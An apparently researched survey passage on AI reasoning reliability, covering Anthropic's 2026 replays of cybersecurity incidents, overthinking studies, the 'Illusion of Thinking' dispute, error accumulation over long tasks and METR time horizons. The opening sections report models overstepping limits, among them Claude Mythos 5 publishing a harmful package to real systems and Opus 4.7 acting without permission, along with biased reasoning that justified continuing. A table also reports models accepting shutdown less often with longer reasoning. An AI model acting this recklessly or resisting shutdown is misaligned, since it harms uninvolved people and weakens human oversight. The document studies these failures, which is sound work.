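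Anthropic warned that these were three isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, though it thought the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It called the belief in a simulation "arguably reasonable" because the prompt ruled out internet access and such tests often include realistic details.

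A strong starting belief is reasonable here, but it doesn't justify holding the belief indefinitely. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation should fall from 99:1 to 99:1,024, a probability of about 9%. If the model instead treats each observation as a sign of a very good simulation, the probability stays at 99%. The fault can therefore lie in how the model interprets the evidence, even when its starting belief is sound.

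### Replaying the evidence

Anthropic later reached much the same conclusion. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the July account and found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which led them to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

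To test for bias, the researchers showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise didn't raise the question. Some of this gap doesn't reflect bias, because the copies didn't see the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. They were also asked directly, whereas the original model volunteered its remarks.

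Changes during the run are harder to excuse, because the prompt stayed the same throughout. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went out at around action 1,400, even though evidence that the systems were real had kept growing. The figure fell after the software first condensed the model's context but jumped to about 40% after the second time, so losing old text didn't consistently help or hurt.

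A model's own text may act here like the duplicated evidence in a looped network. Once it has written that the internet is simulated, that sentence stays in its context window and can pass for independent support. One experiment is consistent with this. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how much the model had written since:

| Model's turns since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
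| --- | --- |
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

Three turns of the model's own activity cancelled more than half of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted evidence. That is a conjecture, because the experiment measured whether the model followed an instruction, not what it believed.

Solipsism explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. An overconfident filter fails because its estimate doesn't change, whereas the model's stated estimate changed a great deal without a matching change in its actions. Only an explicit statement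 that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from using that route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated one instead.

The model's stated probabilities also did not justify its actions. In one replay it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% without any new evidence. Even at 5%, continuing is justified only if the harm to a real target would be less than 19 times the benefit of completing the exercise. Finding a hidden string in a test has very little benefit, so a 5% chance of a real attack should have been enough reason to stop.

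The internal research model is a useful case for Atkinson's conjecture because it spent so much computation on whether the internet it had reached was real, running tests and writing about 50,000 tokens. The evidence was somewhat mixed. Security certificates were genuine, for instance, but some replies came implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to point to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. When asked afterwards, the model always admitted at least some bias.

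The outcome did change when the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. It then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone, and 40% of the time within ten turns of the long deliberation. This suggests that pressure to finish was a more important cause than any shortage of tokens.

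The replays also suggest that the internal model's good behaviour in July may have been luck. From the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Opus 4.7 needed a different correction because its untested assumption was that it had permission. Adding a record showing that the company was years old barely changed its behaviour, since it already treated the company as real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it continued from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. When asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

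Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which makes the open connection a root cause by the definition used. But closing it would not fix the biased reasoning, which would still be there the next time a system's instructions are wrong.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models, and much of it relies on language models to grade the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's report of 5 November 2026 is separate from that investigation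 and concerns the pace of Anthropic's research.

The UK's AI Security Institute examined another incident, from its own testing of Mythos 5 in July 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often treated real targets as simulated there too, and continued even after being told repeatedly that they were real people with no part in the test. This was worse than in Anthropic's replays, where a plain statement had mostly worked, and is further evidence that correcting the belief may not correct the behaviour.

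Newer models do better, but it is hard to tell by how much. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. The results therefore don't show whether they weighed the evidence properly or reached a convenient conclusion that happened to be true. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, express suspicion that they are being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

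## Does a language model reason better the longer it thinks?

Longer thinking makes a language model much better at hard problems, but the gains shrink as the chain of thought grows, and on some questions the extra thinking makes the answers worse. Anthropic's internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real and still got it wrong. Researchers can't tell from a single long run whether a short one would have done better, so they have to vary the length of the thinking while keeping the questions the same.

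### Why long answers look worse than they are

When a model chooses how long to think, its wrong answers tend to have longer chains of thought than its right ones, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) ran R1-32B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, on 560 maths problems without controlling how long it thought. It solved 71.9% of the problems on which it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those on which it used more than 12,000.

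This doesn't show that the extra thinking did harm, because harder problems draw longer chains of thought. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Longer thinking raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy questions and from 30% to 40% on the hard ones. The model thinks briefly about 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, and at length about the rest. Its short answers are right 84% of the time and its long answers about 46%, even though longer thinking helped on both kinds of question.

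The most direct way to control how long a model reasons is budget forcing. If the model starts to finish early, the software adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. Once the budget runs out, the software inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, and the model has to answer. Researchers can also state a budget in the prompt, although models follow it only loosely. Another method is to collect several answers to the same question and compare the longer ones with the shorter.

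Each method has a weakness. The word "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so it may cause doubts the model wouldn't otherwise have had. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the extra length may be a result of an error rather than its cause, because a model that makes an early mistake may write more while trying to sort out the confusion.

### Large gains, then small losses

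Zhou and colleagues used budget forcing on R1-32B and on s1-32B, the small reasoning model that also appeared in the abstention tests. They tried budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. Their main test was 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. They define the marginal utility of a budget of *t* tokens as the accuracy gained from the next 500:

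MU(*t*) = Acc(*t* + 500) − Acc(*t*)

For R1-32B this averages 3.2 percentage points between 500 and 2,000 tokens, and it turns slightly negative after 12,000.

| Thinking budget in tokens | R1-32B, correct | s1-32B, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

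Increasing R1-32B's budget from 500 to 12,000 tokens raised its score by 27.6 points, and increasing it further to 16,000 lowered the score by 0.9 points. With 60 problems, each is worth 1.7 points, so running each problem once could not have produced a 0.9-point loss. Yet Zhou and colleagues describe the runs as deterministic, so repeating a problem should not change the result.

They also counted how often answers flipped from one budget to the next. They report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, R1-32B's answers flipped from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This is the study's most striking result, but it conflicts with the accuracy figures. If it held between 7,000 and 16,000 tokens, accuracy would be lower at 16,000 than at 7,000. Accuracy was 50.2% at 6,000 tokens, 53.8% at 8,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The counts starting from 1,000 tokens are stranger still, with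 142 flips to a right answer and 31 to a wrong one, a net gain of 111 on a test of 60 problems. The accuracy figures are easier to believe, and they peak at 12,000 tokens.

The best budget also varied with the problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded by difficulty, R1-32B did best at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest grade and 7,500 on the hardest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

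The researchers read 80 of the answers that changed from right to wrong. In 54 of them, the model reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16 it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 the text became repetitive or unfocused. In one of the 54, R1-32B had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then suspected that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. The passage where it changed its answer begins with "Wait", the word that budget forcing inserts, so the software may have prompted the doubt. Zhou and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that accuracy also fell with length in 312 long answers that R1-32B wrote without forcing. But those answers came mostly from hard problems, so the fall in accuracy may be due to difficulty rather than length.

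### Losing a right answer

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning to no benefit. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In verbose overthinking, the model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and still gives that answer, so the extra reasoning wastes only time and money. In harmful overthinking, the model reaches the right answer but keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one.

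To tell them apart, the researchers cut each chain of thought at every line break and added a fixed sentence that made the model answer at once. They could then see where the right answer first appeared and whether it lasted. They mostly tested models that reason about images, but they also ran two on text alone:

| Model and test | No chain of thought | Full chain of thought | Stopped at the first right answer |
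| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is the rate of harmful overthinking, which reaches a third of problems on AIME. No real system could achieve the scores in the last column, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the right answer. The column also counts lucky guesses as successes. A program guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of picking the right one at least once in five tries, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 steps.

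Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was about twice as common on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones, whereas random guessing should have produced the opposite pattern, so pure luck is an unlikely explanation. But a model that works through several candidate answers can reach the right one and move on without ever having a good basis for choosing it. In that case, further thinking did less harm than it appears to have done in the table.

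They also found that the chance of the model still being right fell to about 20% roughly 100 steps after it first reached the right answer. Difficulty may explain part of this drop, since hard problems tend to produce long chains, and only long chains can continue for 100 steps after the first right answer.

Stopping the image models as soon as an answer had stayed the same for five steps made their chains of reasoning about half as long, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model that settles on a wrong answer for a while may need the later steps to correct it.

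Another language model sorted 4,842 harmful chains from the image models by the kind of error that spoiled them:

- A visual error misreads the picture. One model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misjudged one side of the wall and changed its answer to five.
- A logical error changes the answer without good grounds. Asked which animal would become scarcer if gulls disappeared, a model first answered krill, which was right. It then switched to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase.
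- A calculation error is a slip in arithmetic, algebra or the choice of formula. This was never the most common kind for any model on any test.

More careful arithmetic would therefore prevent few of these failures. Hu and colleagues point to a different weakness, which is that the models don't reliably use internal signals of an answer's correctness to decide when to stop. Studies of the models' internal activity have found such signals.

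### Questions on which longer thinking hurts

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build questions on which models get worse as they reason for longer. They tested nine models, both by stating reasoning budgets in the prompt and by ranking five answers to the same question by length.

| Task | What could mislead the model | Result of longer reasoning |
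| --- | --- | --- |
| Count two objects, such as an apple and an orange | Irrelevant probabilities or Python code in the question | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with probabilities and to about 80% with code |
| Predict a student's grade | Details such as sleep and stress, which matter less than study time | Opus 4 gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress |
| Solve a logic puzzle with many linked clues | Distracting clues in all but the largest puzzles | The longer of the five answers were less accurate, but stated budgets gave mixed results |
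| Say whether it accepts being switched off | – | Claude Sonnet 4 accepted in 47% of answers, down from 60%, while OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76% |

On the counting tasks, each family of models failed differently. The Claude models considered the simple answer in their chains of thought, then went back to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy held steady under stated reasoning budgets. But when it answered each question five times and the question contained five distractors, its shortest answers were 70% accurate and its longest were 30% accurate.

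OpenAI's models resisted distractors better but were misled by familiar wording. One question mentions a room of people, gives the chance that two of them share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the wording resembles the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle. o3 did better with more distractors, probably because they hid the resemblance.

On the grade task, showing the models some other students' details and grades largely corrected the mistake, even when they had large reasoning budgets. Opus 4 had lacked evidence about which details mattered, and it couldn't get that evidence by thinking for longer.

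Longer reasoning did no such harm on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC. GSM-IC is a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added, so a distractor alone isn't enough to cause the failure. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older collection of tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues designed their own tasks to provoke failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can hurt but not how often it does in ordinary use.

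### Dropping ideas too soon

A long chain of thought can consist of many short attempts, each abandoned before it leads anywhere. This is called underthinking, and it can occur in the same chain as overthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found it in models like OpenAI's o1, which often mark a change of approach with a word such as "alternatively". These models changed approach more often on harder maths problems, and more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

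*SmartSwitch* (2025) found the same two patterns in a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It points out that a model needs to be able to change approach when it reaches a dead end, so switching is a fault only when the model abandons a promising idea before exploring it.

The objection about difficulty applies to both patterns. A hard problem gives a model more reasons to change approach and also makes a wrong answer more likely, so switching and wrong answers would occur together even if switching did no harm. Separating the effect of switching from that of difficulty requires an experiment, such as discouraging the model from switching and running it again on the same problems.

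Underthinking also makes it harder to test whether too little computation caused an error by raising the token budget. If the model uses the extra tokens for more short attempts and still gets the answer wrong, an operator could conclude that computation wasn't the problem. But the same number of tokens might have been enough to work out one of the ideas the model dropped.

### Is there a best length?

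Yuyang Wu and colleagues have proposed a mathematical reason why accuracy should rise with length and then fall. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe the simplest version in *The Deterministic Horizon*. If a task of difficulty *T* takes *N* steps, and the model has capability *M*, each step goes wrong with probability

*T*/(*NM*)

Dividing the task into more steps makes each one easier. Under this formula alone, more steps would always be better. But if each step also carries a small risk of an error that further division can't prevent, such as a copying slip, there is a best number of steps.

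Suppose, for illustration, that a model solving a problem in one step fails half the time, so *T*/*M* is 0.5, and that every step adds a 0.1% risk of a slip. The chance of getting every step right rises from about 50% with one step to a peak of 59% with 12, then falls to 55% with 100 and 37% with 500. Doubling the model's capability shortens the best length to about six steps and raises the chance of success at that length to 77%. A harder task increases the best length, which agrees with the later peak that Zhou and colleagues found on harder problems.

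Guo and colleagues think steps also become less reliable as the chain grows, because the model's attention mechanism gets worse at picking out the current state from everything the model has written. They tested models on puzzles that require rearranging items into a target order. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed thirty. If the error rate per move were constant, a model that solved 78% of the ten-move puzzles would solve about 47% of the thirty-move ones. An error rate that starts at about 2% per move and rises by 0.1 points with each move fits both of GPT-4o's results.

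They also say that extended reasoning caused the failures. The figures don't establish this, because they compare different puzzles rather than different amounts of thinking about the same puzzle. Longer puzzles also have solutions that are harder to find.

Their results with tools are more useful for locating the fault. Models that could use a program to carry out the exact steps reached 76–94% accuracy, compared with 17–42% for a chain of thought alone. In principle a transformer can do this kind of bookkeeping, as with the ball under the cups, but these results suggest that trained models often fail at it even when they have space to write out the steps.

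### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models break down completely once a problem is complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs, and the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
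- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers on a line that has one empty space.
- River Crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on moderately hard puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest ones.

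Two other results in the paper seemed to be evidence of a deep limitation. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought until accuracy was about to collapse, and then wrote shorter ones, even though they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The models also failed at about the same point when the prompt included the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and they only had to follow it.

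*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the experiment. (Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Its clearest objection is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues gave the models such puzzles and marked the models as failing. Those results aren't evidence about reasoning. But the objection doesn't apply to the smaller puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

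Lawsen's second objection is that long solutions run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, while one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds it. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, as one model's output stated. That may explain some of the incomplete lists, but not the illegal moves.

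Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy reliably. This shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves, which they had failed to do even when given the method.

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in how it reasons, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model got each move wrong 0.3% of the time, it would solve five disks 91% of the time, eight disks 46% of the time and ten disks 5% of the time. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong in fewer than 50 with twelve.

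Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether long outputs were the problem in Tower of Hanoi, they asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

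River Crossing gave the opposite result once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. That puzzle is easy despite its size, because one pair can ferry the others across in turn without separating any actor from their own agent. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were much harder, because few sequences of moves solve them.

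The original claim of a general collapse therefore doesn't hold up, but the failures on Tower of Hanoi were real. Output limits don't fully explain them, and neither does a shortage of thinking tokens, since the models left most of their budget unused. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles may be rare on the web, a cause unrelated to computation.

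### Which models the evidence covers

The newest papers on thinking length mostly tested older models. Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, but R1-32B, s1-32B, Qwen3 and InternS1 all date from 2025. Caldarella and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, but only to label errors. The newest models Gema and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4 and o3. The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* involves models from 2025, and GPT-4o is older still.

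These results don't show that any particular 2026 model overthinks, drops ideas too soon or collapses on Tower of Hanoi. The exact budgets are the least likely to carry over to newer models, because in Wu's account the best reasoning length depends on the model's capability as well as the task. To find out whether a current model thinks for too long, an operator has to run it at several budgets on questions with known answers, including easy questions with irrelevant details.

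## Why do reasoning errors build up over long tasks?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Suppose an agent needs 100 correct steps and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, regardless of how earlier steps went. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If its chance of getting each step right were 99.9%, it would finish without an error about 90% of the time.

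Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50%, this gives task lengths of 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish an agent with 99.9% accuracy from one with 99.99%, although the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

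The formula assumes that the error rate never changes and that the agent never repairs an error. Real agents can violate both assumptions.

### What repair can do

An agent can move from 37% to 90% by correcting its mistakes rather than making fewer. A coding agent, for example, often finds its own bugs when it runs the tests. If it finds and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, which has the same effect as getting 99.9% of steps right initially.

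But checking can also introduce errors, because an agent may mistake a correct step for an error and replace it with a wrong one. The table shows the chance of completing 100 steps when 1% of them go wrong before checking.

| Errors repaired | Success if checking does no harm | Success if checking spoils 0.5% of correct steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no checking) | 37% | 37% |
| Half | 61% | 37% |
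| Nine in ten | 90% | 55% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, an agent that repairs half its errors gains nothing from checking, and one that repairs almost all of them still fails two tasks in five. The agent also has to repair errors in time. After Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package and 15 systems ran it, noticing the mistake could not have undone the damage.

### How one mistake leads to another

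To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it sees one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models answered without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just the result of an earlier mistake carrying forward.

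Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. But in histories of the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Three much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 with a correct history but also got worse when the history contained errors.

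Errors may build up because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when the prompt contains correct examples to imitate.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because until then the history contains no mistakes. It therefore doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B rarely reached turn 15 without an error. It matters for repair, because it makes an agent less reliable just after a mistake, when the agent most needs to be reliable.

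Thinking removed the effect of earlier errors in the Qwen3 models tested. With thinking switched on, they were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. This may be because their training rewards success rather than likely text. It may also be because the software deletes the chain of thought after each turn, so the model reasons afresh on the next turn. The models' chains of thought did not refer to their earlier answers.

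Deleting old turns also helped models run without thinking. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the next turn needs only the latest total, but it would fail on a task that depends on a fact from 40 turns earlier.

Asking the models to check their previous total before each turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

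Evidence from more realistic agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks for notes that the agent had repeated its earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. But repetition doesn't prove that one mistake caused the next, because an agent may fail each time for the same underlying reason, such as not knowing how to open a cupboard.

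### Keeping track of the current state

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even large models managed no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps.

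Guo and colleagues found far shorter limits on their rearrangement puzzles. Each of the twelve models they tested fell below 50% accuracy at some puzzle length between 19 and 31 moves. For Claude Opus 4.5, which is newer than Sonnet 4, that length was 27 moves. A step limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task. In these puzzles a model has to find the moves as well as carry them out, whereas Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan.

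The limit also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. According to the formula Guo and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o, the model has a 50% chance of making about 22 moves without an error. For a 95% chance, it can make only two or three.

One explanation for the growing error rate is that the model's attention loses precision, not that it lacks total capacity. By one estimate, GPT-4o's attention could distinguish about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, far more than the roughly 2⁴⁴ possible arrangements of 16 items.

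The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but incomplete. In five models with public weights, attention spread over more of the text as the chain grew, and accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out. Attention spread and accuracy also both change with the length of the puzzle, so length could explain the link. By the paper's calculation, the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to the relevant text, which the researchers did not measure separately.

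There is good evidence that the models weren't running out of context. When the context window of Llama 3.3 70B was cut from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, it still reached the 50% mark at about 28 moves. Telling the models how many moves the solution needed raised accuracy by only 4 to 7 percentage points, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised it by only 0.9. The training experiment used one small model, so it doesn't rule out fixing the problem with training.

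### Mistakes that differ from run to run

Trying again is a simple form of repair, but it works only if the next attempt doesn't repeat the mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this condition holds. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Their main measure is the share due to variance:

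error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

With squared error, a model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0%. If it picks that option half the time and the right one otherwise, it scores 50%, and if it is right nine times in ten, it scores 90%. A high score therefore means that the errors are inconsistent, and a model can score high while making few of them.

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, errors were less consistent on problems where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

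Harder questions produce longer answers, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors in the longer half were clearly more inconsistent, though accuracy was about the same. The same was true of software repairs when they compared runs with more and fewer actions. However, a run may be long because it has already gone wrong.

Raising the thinking budget had the opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons for longer on its own, this may therefore be partly a sign of confusion, while a larger budget may give it room to correct itself.

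Averaging several answers reduces inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. Bias stayed the same. An agent often can't use this method, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

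Voting has also been less effective on long chains of steps. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B generate several quick answers for the running total at each turn, then picked one by vote. This helped only marginally, and a chain of thought using about the same number of tokens overall did much better.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will fail on hard tasks mostly in inconsistent ways, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. But long reasoning can also produce the same mistake repeatedly. When Anthropic replayed a run of its internal research model, the model usually reached the same wrong conclusion about the internet. The replays may have been more alike because they started from the same transcript, but an agent that retries from a flawed history also starts from its earlier mistakes.

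### What limited memory adds

A fact can be in the context window and still have no effect on the answer. Song and colleagues describe one form of this, proactive interference, in which old information disrupts the retrieval of updates, and report in their survey that it affects language models much more than people. For example, an agent might record that a warehouse holds 40 boxes, then 35, then 28, and later plan a delivery as if it still held 40. A larger context window wouldn't help, since all three figures were already in it.

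An early guess can have the same effect as an outdated fact. People often explain what they want a little at a time, so a model that answers at once has to guess the rest, and its guess stays in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recreates this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces, which a second language model, playing the user, reveals over several turns. The conversation continues until the model being tested answers correctly or no pieces remain, so the model can correct a wrong early answer as new details arrive. Getting lost is therefore partly a failure to make that correction. Song and colleagues report a similar weakness, called anchoring, in which the first information a model receives has too much influence on its reasoning.

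Agents on very long tasks can lose information they need, because their software has to discard text before the context window fills up. A common solution is to have the model summarise its history and continue from the summary. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries. Details that matter only at the end, such as an instruction not to change a certain folder, are especially at risk because nothing in the meantime shows that they are important.

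A summary may also keep a conclusion but drop the reason for it, which recreates the problem that truth maintenance systems were built to solve. Software faults can remove reasons too. One in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the agent's earlier reasoning.

Losing earlier context can also help, as it did when Gemma 3's old mistakes were no longer in its context. An ideal summary would remove the errors and keep the facts, but a model that could reliably tell them apart would have less need for a summary to correct its mistakes. Condensing the context also had mixed effects in the Mythos 5 replays.

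### What METR's time horizons say about reliability

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR runs each agent six times on every task in a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, then fits a curve to the results. In May 2026 it put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

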